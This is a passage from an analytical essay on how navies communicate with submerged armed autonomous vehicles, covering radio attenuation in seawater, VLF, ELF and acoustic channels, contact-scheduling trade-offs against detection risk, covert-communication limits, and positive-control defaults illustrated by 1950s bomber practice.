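The standard measure is skin depth, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to about 37% of what it was. For a good conductor it is

δ = 1 / √(πfμσ),

where f is the frequency in hertz, σ (sigma) is the conductivity, and μ (mu) is the magnetic permeability, which is practically the same in seawater as in a vacuum. Seawater typically has a conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). At that value the formula becomes about 252/√f metres.

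At 100 MHz, in the FM radio band, the skin depth is 2.5 centimetres. It is about 1.8 metres at 20 kHz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band of 3 to 30 kHz, and about 29 metres at 76 Hz. In brackish water that conducts a quarter as well as seawater, low-frequency signals travel twice as far.

A signal loses about 8.7 decibels for each skin depth of water it passes through, and every 10 decibels lost cuts its power tenfold. For a 20 kHz signal, 20 metres of water is 11.2 skin depths, so the signal loses about 98 decibels and keeps roughly one six-billionth of its power. A 76 Hz signal loses only 6 decibels over the same distance and keeps about a quarter of its power. It would have to go down about 325 metres to lose as much as the 20 kHz signal loses in 20.

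Dea, Radosevic and colleagues (2017), in *Land and Undersea Field Testing of Very Low Frequency RF Antennas*, tested the theory in San Diego harbour. When they lowered a loop antenna to the harbour floor, about six metres down, 25 kHz signals from a distant shore station weakened by 28 decibels. The formula predicted 31. The researchers attributed the difference to waves, uncertain salinity and signals that travelled partly through air.

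Water weakens background radio noise along with the signal, so a loss of 98 decibels need not prevent reception. Dea and colleagues explain that lowering an antenna does little harm to reception until the signal is fainter than the noise from the receiver's own electronics. The maximum depth therefore depends on the transmitter, the receiver and the data rate, which may be why published figures for VLF disagree. *The Next Leap Forward*, a student paper by Davis, a naval officer, gives a few feet, while *Vigil finale* (2021), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a few tens of metres.

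A craft can receive a message somewhat deeper if it is sent more slowly, because the receiver can use a narrower band, which lets in less noise, but lowering the frequency helps far more. Dea and colleagues calculated that cutting the bandwidth to a tenth would let an antenna receive one 55.5 kHz signal at 4.3 metres instead of 2.9. The same cut would gain about two metres at 20 kHz and about 33 metres at 76 Hz.

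### The available channels

These are rough figures for the main ways of reaching a submerged craft.

| Channel | Usable depth | Data rate | Reach | Must the craft transmit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF broadcast | Metres to a few tens of metres | Tens to hundreds of bits per second | Thousands of kilometres | No, and it can't reply this way |
| Extremely low frequency | A hundred metres or more | Well under one bit per second | Almost worldwide | No, and it can't reply this way |
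| Satellite, by raised antenna or buoy | Antenna at the surface | Thousands to millions of bits per second | Worldwide | Only on two-way links |
| Sound | Any, if conditions allow | Thousands of bits per second over a few kilometres, much less at long range | Usually up to about 20 km | Only to reply |

VLF is still in regular use. PEO C4I, the US Navy office that buys its communications systems, lists a worldwide changeover to a new VLF messaging system among its recent work. Shore stations need antennas over 1,000 feet tall on hundreds of acres, so no submarine can carry a transmitter. A receiving antenna can be much smaller, and the loop in San Diego harbour was only a metre across. According to Robinson in *Silent Service Connects*, a submarine travelling deep and fast in about 2006 could receive 50 to 75 baud (symbols per second) but could send nothing. At the time, the US Navy planned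 to raise the VLF data rate to 800 bits per second.

A submarine that is too deep for VLF can trail a wire or a buoy nearer the surface to receive it. Suppose the submersible in the invented strait lies on the seabed at 60 metres with no such buoy. The water above it would weaken a 20 kHz signal by about 293 decibels, a loss no transmitter could overcome. It would weaken a 76 Hz signal by only 18 decibels.

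The US Navy used that lower frequency for its extremely low frequency system. On a voyage that began in December 1972, a submerged submarine in the North Atlantic received a 20-character test message from Wisconsin at 0.03 bits per second, according to Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications*. At five bits a character, enough for a 26-letter alphabet, the message would have taken nearly an hour. In the same series of tests, receivers decoded signals more than 6,000 kilometres from a transmitter that radiated less than one watt.

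The finished system had two transmitters, in Wisconsin and Michigan, and reached submarines almost worldwide at depths of hundreds of feet, according to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site, Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001). The Wisconsin site alone had more than 28 miles of overhead line, but the two transmitters together radiated only eight watts. Because the link was slow, the navy mostly used it to tell a submarine to come up and collect a longer message by other means. The navy closed both transmitters in 2004. Davis attributes the closure to high cost and low data rates, though the navy said at the time that improvements in VLF had made the system unnecessary. Russia, India and China have also built transmitters of this kind.

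Satellites offer far more capacity, but their signals don't get into the water, so a submarine has to raise an antenna or float one on a buoy. For about 2006, Robinson gives rates of up to 64 kilobits per second for submarines with an antenna at the surface, with megabits per second to follow. Some satellite services only broadcast, so the craft can listen without transmitting, while others need signals in both directions. Uncrewed vehicles generally have to surface to send large amounts of data, as Davis notes, and surfacing makes them easier to detect.

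Sound travels much further through water than radio does. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives a range of up to 20 kilometres. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives tens or even hundreds of kilometres at 1 to 10 kHz, but only tens of metres above 100 kHz. The two papers' figures are compatible because higher-pitched sound fades sooner, though it carries more data. An acoustic modem uses 10 to 100 watts while sending and several watts while listening. At three watts, listening continuously for 30 days would take about 2.2 kilowatt-hours, so a small battery-powered vehicle may have to listen only at set times.

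The sender of the sound must also be fairly close to the submerged craft. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, dealt with this in a Scottish sea loch by using an uncrewed surface craft as a relay. An operator on shore sent it a command over Wi-Fi, and it passed the command by sound to a survey vehicle below, using modems set for a range of 3.5 kilometres. A navy could do the same in its own waters, but a relay on the surface of a hostile strait might not survive long.

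### What became of Deep Siren

In the 2000s the US Navy tried to reach submerged submarines by using satellites and sound together. Deep Siren, a pager from the American company Raytheon, used a disposable buoy about a metre long. The buoy received a message by satellite and converted it into sound, which the submarine picked up on its sonar. According to Scientific American's *Navy Mulls New Way to Enhance, Hide Submarine Communications*, sender and receiver shared a stored vocabulary and the software matched words to tones, so the crew got something like a text message. Without Deep Siren, an urgent message might have to wait eight hours for the submarine to come up.

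Raytheon told Robinson that in early experiments the sound carried over 100 miles in deep water and about a third as far in shallow, noisy water. Scientific American gave the range as "175 miles (240 kilometers)", but those two distances don't match. In June 2008 a US submarine launched 12 of the buoys in a trial, according to GlobalSecurity's web page *Deep Siren*. A year later Raytheon announced a successful trial for Britain in *New Submarine Communications Technology for UK Royal Navy* (2009).

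By then Deep Siren had probably lost its main customer. Lockheed Martin (2009) announced in February of that year that it would lead development of three types of buoy for the US Navy, one of which, like Deep Siren, would convert between radio and sound. Raytheon went on improving Deep Siren with its own money and looked for other buyers. Lockheed Martin (2010) reported that the rival buoys passed their critical design review in July 2010. Fein, writing in the trade press, expected tests that August and development models the next year. It is unclear whether either system entered regular service.

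Signal buoys might suit recalls better than they suited submarines on patrol. Somebody has to drop the buoy within range, which is risky in wartime and gives away roughly where the submarine is. After a ceasefire there is less to hide, so a navy could tell the other side what it was doing and drop buoys along the whole strait, each repeating the recall until its battery ran out. This would work only if the weapon had a receiver for the signal and was still within range.

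### Receiving and acknowledging

A craft that only listens transmits nothing, so a broadcast needn't reveal which craft received it. For the same reason, headquarters can't tell whether any craft has received the order.

Repeating the message makes up for missed contacts, but not for a broken receiver. If there is a 5% chance that the vehicle's receiver has failed, the chance that it gets the recall can't rise above 95%, however often headquarters repeats it. With ten such vehicles, the chance that all ten have received it is at most 60%, and headquarters can't tell from the broadcasts which ones haven't.

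On its weekly contact schedule, the submersible in the invented strait should have received the recall by 16 March, but the navy can't confirm that it did without a reply. During a ceasefire, a government that only hopes its weapons have stopped may be reluctant to tell the other side that the strait is safe, and the other side has good reason to doubt such a promise anyway.

The craft can't reply by VLF or extremely low frequency radio. It has to use sound or bring an antenna to the surface, and transmitting may give away its position. If no reply comes, headquarters can't tell whether the craft missed the recall, obeyed it but couldn't answer, or had already sunk.

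The vehicle's reply to an order can also get lost. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. This is a problem when two parties must act together or not at all. A recall is easier because the vehicle should stop whether or not headquarters knows it has stopped.

The American extremely low frequency stations transmitted an idle signal when they had no orders to send, so a submarine crew could tell a lack of new orders from a loss of reception. An uncrewed vehicle could make the same check, but its designers would still have to decide what it should do when the signal disappears.

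### How long a message takes

The sizes in this table are illustrative and assume five bits per character. The rates are those of the 1972 test, a slow VLF broadcast, and a satellite link from about 2006.

| Message | Size | At 0.03 bits per second | At 50 bits per second | At 64,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel", as a three-letter code | 15 bits | 8 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Almost instant |
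| A new end date | 30 bits | 17 minutes | 0.6 seconds | Almost instant |
| Four corners of a safe corridor | 300 bits | 2.8 hours | 6 seconds | Almost instant |
| A new mission plan | 800,000 bits | 309 days | 4.4 hours | 13 seconds |

A plan that took 309 days to arrive would be useless. Sending it over VLF would take 4.4 hours if nothing went wrong, and other craft would have to wait for the channel. In practice, a new plan has to be sent by satellite link or by sound from close by. In the Scottish trial, the team similarly uploaded the survey plan from a laptop in the launch boat, and the operator on shore later sent only the command to start.

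The "cancel" message can be so short because the staff and the vehicle share a list of possible messages. Three letters allow 17,576 combinations, and the staff can give each one a meaning before departure. The vehicle must also be able to tell a real code from a forged one. A 64-bit authentication code would add 36 minutes at the slowest rate and just over a second at 50 bits per second. The navy could instead load secret code groups that work only once, so that the correct three letters would themselves authenticate the order. An enemy who guessed would have one chance in 17,576 per attempt. Those odds may be good enough for a cancellation, since a successful forgery usually ends only a mission, but accepting them for an attack order would be reckless.

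Addressing vehicles individually takes time as well. At 0.03 bits per second, separate cancellations for a hundred vehicles would take about 14 hours to send. A single code that stopped all of them would take eight minutes, but the navy couldn't use it to recall only the vehicles in one strait and leave the rest working.

### Which political decisions fit the slowest links

The length of a message depends mostly on whether anyone foresaw the decision before the vehicle left. If the staff stored a second set of rules that limits the vehicle to self-defence, a new cabinet can switch to it with a three-letter message. An order to resume is as short as an order to stop. But if the cabinet wants a rule that nobody foresaw, such as sparing any frigate escorting an aid convoy, someone has to describe it in terms the software can apply, and that may take a whole new plan.

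The slowest links can carry a ceasefire, a withdrawn mandate, an earlier end date or an order to return home. Staff can send a safe corridor by very low frequency (VLF) radio, or by extremely low frequency if they stored several possible corridors on the vehicle beforehand and need only choose one. The sale of some frigates to a neutral state is harder to convey, because the vehicle would need a description that distinguishes those frigates from their sister ships. The difference may be too subtle to describe in a few hundred bits or for the vehicle's sensors to detect.

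A government that can't send a submerged vehicle detailed new orders can still tell it to stop, because staff can foresee that they may need to stop a mission even when they can't foresee why. The cabinet worried about aid convoys could cancel the mission, bring the vehicle home and load the new rule there. That would mean losing weeks of patrol, and commanders might press the cabinet to leave the old order in place and hope that no convoy came. Cancelling is the safer choice when the new policy narrows permission to attack.

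For most recalls, then, the data rate matters little. Even at 0.03 bits per second, the order takes eight minutes to send, less than a thousandth of the week between contacts in the invented strait. The wait until the vehicle next listens is much longer, and a navy can shorten it only by having the vehicle listen more often or by using a signal that reaches it where it lies.

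## How often to make contact, and what each contact costs

The submersible in the invented strait listens for messages once a week. Listening daily would bring it news of a ceasefire sooner, but to make contact it may have to rise, raise an antenna or send a reply, and an enemy may notice. Less frequent contact keeps it better hidden, but it then spends longer under orders that its government may have withdrawn.

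Soviet submarines near Cuba in 1962 revealed their positions by radio and still missed a message they badly needed. US Navy listening posts tracked them by locating the source of their short bursts of radio traffic with command posts, though the Americans couldn't decipher the messages, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Washington had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that American ships would drop small, harmless explosives as a signal to surface, but the Soviet commanders said in later interviews that they never received this notice. On 27 October the captain of one submarine, B-59, came close to using his nuclear torpedo (National Security Archive, 2022).

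### How the risk adds up

Suppose the enemy detects each contact with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n contacts go undetected is then (1 − p)^n. The table gives that chance for a 90-day mission. Its values of p, like all the inputs in this section, are illustrative.

| Contact | Contacts in 90 days | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 90 | 64% | 16% | 1% |
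| Weekly | 12 | 94% | 78% | 54% |
| Monthly | 3 | 98.5% | 94% | 86% |

A craft that runs a one-in-200 risk of detection each day has more than a one-in-three chance of being detected at least once in 90 days.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that contacts are independent. Suppose the enemy has a search force in the area during one mission in ten, that this force detects 5% of contacts, and that nobody is searching during the other nine missions. The average risk is still 0.5% per contact, but a craft that makes contact daily gets through 90% of its missions unnoticed, and one that makes contact weekly gets through 95%. The contact schedule then matters much less than whether a search force is present. The formula can also be too optimistic. An enemy may be able to work out where to search by combining two faint signals that would be useless separately, which makes later contacts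 riskier than earlier ones.

### The best interval

To compare the two risks, a planner has to put them in the same unit. Let C be the harm from detection, measured in days of acting on a superseded order. A value of 30 means that the planner considers detection as bad as 30 such days. If the craft makes contact every T days, it makes 1/T contacts a day, and each has an expected cost of pC. The earlier model gives the other cost. With order-changing events at a rate of λ a day, the craft spends an average of λT/2 of each day under a superseded order. The total cost per day is therefore

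pC/T + λT/2.

The first term falls as contacts become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −pC/T² + λ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2pC/λ).

With p at 0.5%, C at 30 days and four order-changing events a year, the best interval is about 5.2 days. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 days |
| Detection four times as likely (p = 2%) | 10.5 days |
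| Acting on a superseded order ten times as bad (C = 3 days) | 1.7 days |
| One event every 30 days, as might happen around a peace negotiation | 3.0 days |
| 0.6 events a year, the British rate for changes of prime minister | 13.5 days |

C falls to 3 in the third row because it is measured in superseded days. If each of those days is ten times as bad, detection is equivalent to only a tenth as many of them.

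Because of the square root, a planner doesn't need very good estimates. An interval twice or half the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. With the original inputs, the best interval is 5.2 days, and weekly contact raises the total cost by just 4%. But daily contact raises it to about 2.7 times the minimum, and contact every 30 days raises it to about three times.

Maintenance engineers have studied the same trade-off for decades. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe it as balancing the cost of inspecting a system against the cost of leaving it broken until the next inspection. Computer scientists face it when they decide how often a long calculation should save its progress in case of a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) adds the same two terms and finds, as here, that their sum is lowest when they are equal.

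Some of this work relaxes the model's assumptions. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average time between the last save and a crash is half the interval, whatever statistical pattern the crashes follow. By the same reasoning, a government changes its mind on average half an interval before the next contact, even if such changes don't follow a Poisson process, as long as nobody times them to fit the contacts. For planners who don't know λ, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a schedule that limits the worst-case damage.

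### A study of secrecy and freshness together

The formula treats p as a given number. Researchers in covert communication study how to send a message without anyone noticing the transmission, and they try to work out what determines p. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) say their paper, *Covert Communications with Constrained Age of Information*, was the first to consider how hiding a transmission affects the age of the receiver's information.

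The model has a sender, a receiver and a warden trying to detect the sender. In each time slot, the sender transmits a fresh update with a fixed probability. The receiver constantly emits radio noise to mask these transmissions. The warden measures the total power in each slot and guesses whether the sender was transmitting. He knows the power of both transmitters, but the strength of the noise reaching him varies unpredictably, so he can't be sure whether a high reading includes a message.

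The receiver sometimes fails to decode an update, and the sender doesn't repeat it. The average age of the receiver's information, in slots, is one divided by the product of the chance of transmitting and the chance of decoding. Wang and colleagues look for the transmission probability that makes the warden wrong as often as possible while keeping the average age below a limit. Earlier work mostly assumed that the sender transmits half the time. Wang and colleagues find that this isn't always best, and that a strict limit on age can force the sender to transmit more often, which makes the warden's job easier. For example, if the receiver decodes 80% of updates and the average age must not exceed two slots, the sender has to transmit in at least 62.5% of slots. Stronger masking noise can even help the warden, because it also interferes with the receiver, so the sender must transmit more often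 to keep the information fresh.

The general conclusion that fresher information reduces secrecy probably applies at sea, but the paper's numbers don't. In the paper, the sender hides and the receiver openly makes noise, whereas a submerged craft waiting for orders is a hidden receiver, and its sender is a publicly known shore station. The model also assumes radio through air, with a signal that fades at random, while seawater absorbs radio steadily with depth.

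The measure of secrecy is also a poor fit for an armed submersible. It counts how often the warden guesses wrong about a slot, so a sender that never transmits scores zero, because a warden who always guesses "silent" is always right. Yet silence is the submersible's safest behaviour. Its navy cares whether the enemy ever learns that the craft is there, and the (1 − p)^n formula fits that concern better.

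### The square-root limit

There is a more fundamental limit on how much anyone can send without detection. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) analyzes a sender whose signal reaches both the intended receiver and a warden through random background noise. The warden can raise a false alarm when nobody is transmitting, or miss a transmission when somebody is. If he ignored his equipment and guessed, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to one. Bash and colleagues call a transmission safe if even the warden's best test leaves that sum very close to one.

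Researchers have proved that in n uses of a channel, each a chance to send one symbol, a sender can transmit at most a number of bits proportional to √n without being detected. If the sender tries to exceed this limit, then as n grows, either an adversary monitoring the channel becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

The reason is that the warden can add up all the power he receives. Over n uses of the channel, the random variation in the total noise grows only as √n, so a sender can add only roughly that much extra power before the total looks suspicious. At very low power, the number of bits that get through is proportional to the power, so it also grows only as √n. A sender with four times as long to transmit can safely send only twice as many bits, and the safe number of bits per use shrinks towards zero as n grows.

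Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) extended this result to a broad class of channels and calculated the exact constants in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*. The proof by Bash and colleagues requires the sender and receiver to share a secret beforehand. Bloch (2015) showed in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* that the secret can be shorter than Bash and colleagues had thought, or unnecessary if the receiver's channel is good enough compared with the warden's.

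The limit has held up in recent work. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, assume the warden knows everything he could physically find out, including the timing and calibration of the equipment, and can subtract any public signals before he starts looking. The safe message length still grows as √n, and the noise left after the subtraction determines the constant. Bouette, Luzzi and Bloch (2025), in *Covert Capacity of AWGN Channels under Average Error Probability*, find that a sender who accepts a small chance of a decoding error can send somewhat more. According to a summary of Luzzi's talk in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), the square-root law also applies to other kinds of noise she has studied. However, *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) describes special cases in which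 the safe rate doesn't shrink to zero, for instance when information about the state of the channel is available.

On a long mission, the allowance doesn't renew with each contact. Wang, Wornell and Zheng note that repeating a transmission raises the warden's chance of detecting it. In Ahmadi and colleagues' formula, the safe message length is proportional to the square root of the detection risk the sender accepts, as they measure risk. Suppose a navy fixes the total risk for a 90-day mission and divides it equally among replies of the same duration. Each of 90 daily replies can then carry only about 18% as much as each of three monthly ones. If a monthly reply could safely carry 300 bits, a daily one could carry about 55, which is enough to acknowledge a recall but not to report much else.

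This limit applies to a craft's replies, since the craft is normally silent. It doesn't apply to orders from a shore station that transmits all the time, because the station isn't trying to hide that it is on and can hide real orders among filler. In theory, the station can therefore send orders freely, while the craft must limit its replies. The theory doesn't give a value of p for any real craft. An enemy at sea can also look for the antenna or the hull, which none of these models include.

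### When the craft only listens

If listening carried no risk or other downside, p would be zero, the formula would give an interval of zero, and the craft should listen continuously. Lo and Bloch (2026) reach the same conclusion for a different problem in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, which studies someone who wants to detect a change as quickly as possible while hiding that she is checking. They have to assume that she learns nothing by passively observing, because otherwise she could wait and listen, and hiding would be trivial.

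When she can learn only by active probing, the need to hide slows her down a great deal. Careful probing shortens her average delay somewhat, but it can't improve the leading term in the formula for that delay, and the gain follows a square-root law like the one for messages. The analogy with a weapon is loose, since each probe in the paper gives only a statistical hint, while a single authenticated message can settle whether an order still stands. Still, it suggests that a navy gains more from a broadcast the craft can receive passively than from having the craft ask whether its orders are still good.

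Listening uses power, and a craft on the seabed may have to rise to hear a broadcast. If the burden of listening is a hundredth that of a two-way contact, the best interval falls to a tenth, from 5.2 days to about 12 and a half hours. The navy could then have the craft listen twice a day and reply perhaps once a month, or never.

Headquarters still needs a reply to confirm a recall. After a ceasefire, that confirmation may well be worth the risk of revealing the craft, because C falls once the war is over and hiding the craft matters less. But the craft has no information that C has fallen until the recall arrives, so the recall has to include an instruction to reply.

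### Fixed dates and contact after an event

A fixed schedule suits the treaty deadlines discussed earlier, but an enemy who learns it knows when to search. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, calculated how much secret timing helps a sender. If the warden doesn't know which of T slots the sender will use (T here is a number of slots, not an interval), the safe message length grows as √(n log T) instead of √n. Increasing the number of possible slots from a hundred to ten thousand therefore raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4. This suggests that a navy that disclosed its contact dates as part of a ceasefire might give up less than it feared, although the result concerns hidden radio signals, not ships waiting at the right place and time.

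Planners can also schedule contacts around known political dates. Suppose a 90-day mission has contacts on days 30, 60 and 90, and a newly elected government takes office on day 40. The craft will follow the old government's orders for another 20 days. Moving the second contact to day 41 cuts this to one day and adds no risk of detection.

Most events don't have a known date, but even a rough forecast may help. *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) found that even a poor predictor of crashes can save a computer a significant amount of time, and that catching most of the crashes matters far more than avoiding false alarms. For a weapon, this would mean scheduling a contact after every date on which policy could plausibly change, such as the end of a round of talks, even if most of those dates pass without a change. False alarms may do more harm at sea, though, because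 each unnecessary contact is another chance for the weapon to be detected.

The craft could keep its orders current with the fewest risky contacts if headquarters summoned it only when something had changed. With four such changes a year, it would make about one risky contact in 90 days, compared with 17 at the best fixed interval, and the chance of detection would fall from about 8% to 0.5%. This works only if the summons can reach the craft where it lies, as signals from the old extremely low frequency system could.

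A station that transmits only when there is news also reveals when news arrives. Sathyavageeswaran, Sarwate and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems*, model an eavesdropper who can't read a system's updates but can see when they are sent. They find that, for a given amount of leaked information, updates stay fresher if the system sends them on a timer than if the arrival of news triggers each one. Their examples come from smart homes and medical monitoring, but a government in secret peace talks has a similar problem. A burst of messages to its submersibles could reveal that something had been agreed, though this hardly matters once a ceasefire is public.

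### When a window is missed

The formula has assumed so far that every contact succeeds. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability q and carries the same risk of detection whether it succeeds or not. The average age of the craft's orders then rises from T/2 to T(2 − q)/(2q), and the best interval becomes

T = √(2pC/λ) × √(q/(2 − q)).

If half of the contact attempts fail, the best interval between attempts falls from 5.2 days to 3.0. The craft then makes about 30 attempts in 90 days instead of 17, and its chance of detection rises from about 8% to 14%. Even on this schedule, the total cost is about 1.7 times what it would be if every attempt succeeded. Unreliable contact therefore increases both the risk of detection and the time spent under superseded orders.

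This assumes that failures are independent. If a storm or a jammer blocks several attempts in a row, trying more often adds risk without providing new information, and the craft would do better to wait until conditions change.

It also matters whether the craft can tell that it missed something, which it usually can if the station sends an idle signal between orders. Without that signal, the craft can miss an order without knowing it, much as an inspection can overlook a fault in a machine. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out the best schedule for such inspections.

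### Who sets the schedule

In the maintenance papers, the machine's owner pays for both the inspections and the breakdowns. With an armed submersible, the risks of making contact and of going without it fall on different people. If contact lets the enemy find the craft, the commander loses a scarce weapon, the weeks spent positioning it, and perhaps the secret of how others like it operate. If the craft misses new orders and sinks a frigate four days into a ceasefire, the government may be back at war.

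Suppose that the commander sets C at 30 days and the government, which considers an unwanted attack ten times as bad, sets it at 3. Over a 90-day mission, with p at 0.5% and four events a year, their schedules compare as follows:

| | Commander (C = 30 days) | Government (C = 3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between contacts | 5.2 days | 1.7 days |
| Chance of detection during the mission | 8% | 24% |
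| Expected time under superseded orders | 2.6 days | 0.8 days |

Over a hundred missions, the government's schedule would lead to about 16 more detected craft and about 18 fewer ships exposed to an attack that their own side's diplomats thought they had prevented. These figures assume that a ship matching the stored description passes every ten days and that every change of orders narrows the permission to attack. Whoever picks the interval between contacts is also making a political judgment about how many submersibles a ship full of sailors is worth. Naval expertise can help to estimate the figures, but it can't settle that question.

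The formula can also run backwards. Given a schedule, C = λT²/(2p) shows how bad detection would have to be to justify it.

| Contact every | Implied C | Ships exposed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.1 days | 0.1 |
| Week | 54 days | 5 |
| 30 days | 986 days | 99 |

With these inputs, a navy that makes contact every 30 days acts as if losing one craft's secrecy were as bad as exposing about a hundred ships to unwanted attack. Few ministers would agree to that if asked directly. The navy could argue that p is really 5%, which would lower the figure to about ten ships.

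In that answer, the best interval depends on p and C only through their product, so quadrupling the estimate of p has the same effect as quadrupling C. The navy supplies the estimate of p, and the minister usually has no way to check it, so a minister could set C and still lose control of the schedule. The navy can't choose a good interval alone either, because the government may know things about λ that it hasn't told the navy, such as the existence of secret peace talks.

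Unless the navy guards against it, contact will probably become less frequent over time. Frequent contact helps the enemy find craft, and the navy notices each time one is found. But a weapon operating under superseded orders has no visible effect unless a ship happens to pass and the weapon fires, which might not happen for decades. A commander who lengthened the interval between contacts from one week to three would therefore most likely notice only that the enemy found fewer craft.

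Political leaders don't always want more contact than their commanders do. A government that has sent an armed craft into a neutral country's waters may fear discovery more than the navy does. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more likely to accept risky autonomy when they fear that a nuclear attack would leave them unable to retaliate. Such a government might set C so high that almost any contact looked too dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them. An update window has a further drawback for that regime, because plotters who seized the codes could use it too.

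The staff have to load the contact schedule before departure, so it can go out of date like any other preloaded order. If peace talks open in the third week of a mission and make policy changes four times as likely, the best interval between contacts halves, but the craft will keep to the old interval until its next contact. The staff can store a second, more frequent schedule on board and switch to it with a short code, as they would for new rules of engagement. They could also make the more frequent schedule the standard one and require a new government decision to relax it.

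## What the weapon does when no message comes

Even if a navy plans its contacts carefully, the submersible in the invented strait will sometimes have gone a week or more without a message when a frigate matching its stored description comes into range. Whether it fires depends on a rule its designers loaded before departure. Under positive control, the weapon attacks only if it receives a further order to proceed. Under the opposite default, "continue unless recalled", it carries out its orders unless a cancelling message arrives.

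The two defaults lead to different attacks only when a message fails to arrive in time. A weapon under positive control that misses the order to proceed does not attack a target that its government wanted to hit. If a weapon continues unless recalled and the recall doesn't reach it, it attacks a ship that its government wanted to leave alone.

### Bombers that turned back

The US Air Force developed positive control for its nuclear bombers in the late 1950s. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, feared a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground and wanted them able to take off within 15 minutes. But a radar warning could be false. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the solution, which the Air Force called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off on warning and fly towards their targets, but at a set point on the route they would turn for home unless they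 had received the "go" word.

The memorandum dates from 1958. One online copy of the U.S. Air Force text is dated 10 March 1956, but its last paragraph describes the chief of staff's instruction of 1 March 1958 to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency. The State Department's official edition prints no date but includes the same paragraph, and the reference number, CSAFM-72-58, also ends in 58.

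The name came from engineering. Time's *Fail Safe* compared the procedure to the dead man's throttle on a train, which stops the train if the driver dies and lets go. Positive control covered only the flight out to the turning point. Crews who received a go order had to check it with their base and then wait for a separate confirmation, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. After that they would fly on to the target unless headquarters recalled them, which it could do at any time before they dropped their bombs. Continuing without further orders made sense because the president's decision would be only hours old.

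In tests over several months, the go word reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, about five bombers in every hundred would have turned back by mistake in a real war, which would hardly have weakened the attack. If the crews had instead been ordered to continue unless recalled, and a recall was as reliable as the go word, then after a false alarm about five in every hundred would have gone on to drop hydrogen bombs on the Soviet Union. If each crew missed the recall independently, the chance that all hundred heard it would have been about 0.6%.

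SAC used positive control in Head Start, an exercise that kept some B-52 bombers in the air at all times from 15 September to 15 December 1958. The bombers flew from Maine over Canada and Greenland. According to the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), SAC planned to launch one every six hours for a 20-hour flight, and for about 18 of those hours the bomber would have enough fuel to reach Soviet targets. Burr (2010) reports that headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and that another version of the message would have committed them to combat. Like the idle signal from the extremely low frequency stations, the routine messages let a crew that kept receiving them be fairly sure that headquarters had not sent a go order.

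Positive control suited these flights well. The crews took off before anyone had decided to attack, so the government wanted them to turn back unless it decided otherwise. A mistaken return wasted one flight, because the bomber could refuel and take off again. The crew would have had to return for fuel within about a day anyway, and headquarters could normally reach them by radio until then. The submersible's government, by contrast, does want an attack when the vehicle leaves port. A mistaken return wastes weeks, and the vehicle stays out for a month and checks for messages once a week.

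Even for bombers, the Air Force's claims were too strong. The memorandum promised a force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Nathan Twining, called the system foolproof. But the system depended on crews obeying orders. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic lock stopped crews from arming and dropping their bombs. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) found that work on the communications and computers SAC needed to control its force met "endless problems and failures".

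Positive control did not prevent accidents. The programme of keeping armed bombers in the air ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 and spilled radioactive debris. A government may also send weapons out more often if the default makes it seem safe to do so. And the other side can't tell from radar whether a bomber will turn back or has orders to attack.

### The two errors in numbers

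Suppose a message has a 0.9 chance of reaching the submersible. Suppose also that when a target appears, there is a 0.7 chance that the government still wants the attack.

| Default | Message that matters | Error if it goes missing | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Order to proceed | A wanted attack doesn't happen | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
| Continue unless recalled | Recall | An unwanted attack happens | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |

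Positive control goes wrong more than twice as often here, but it may still be the better choice, because a missed attack and an unwanted one may not be equally bad. Let M be the harm from a missed attack and W the harm from an unwanted one. The expected harm is 0.07M with positive control and 0.03W without it, so positive control is better if W is more than about 2.3 times M. A government that considers sinking a frigate during a ceasefire ten times as bad as letting one escape in wartime should choose positive control.

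The reliability of the radio does not affect which default is better. If 99% of messages got through, both errors would be a tenth as common, so the choice would matter less, but the threshold would still be 2.3.

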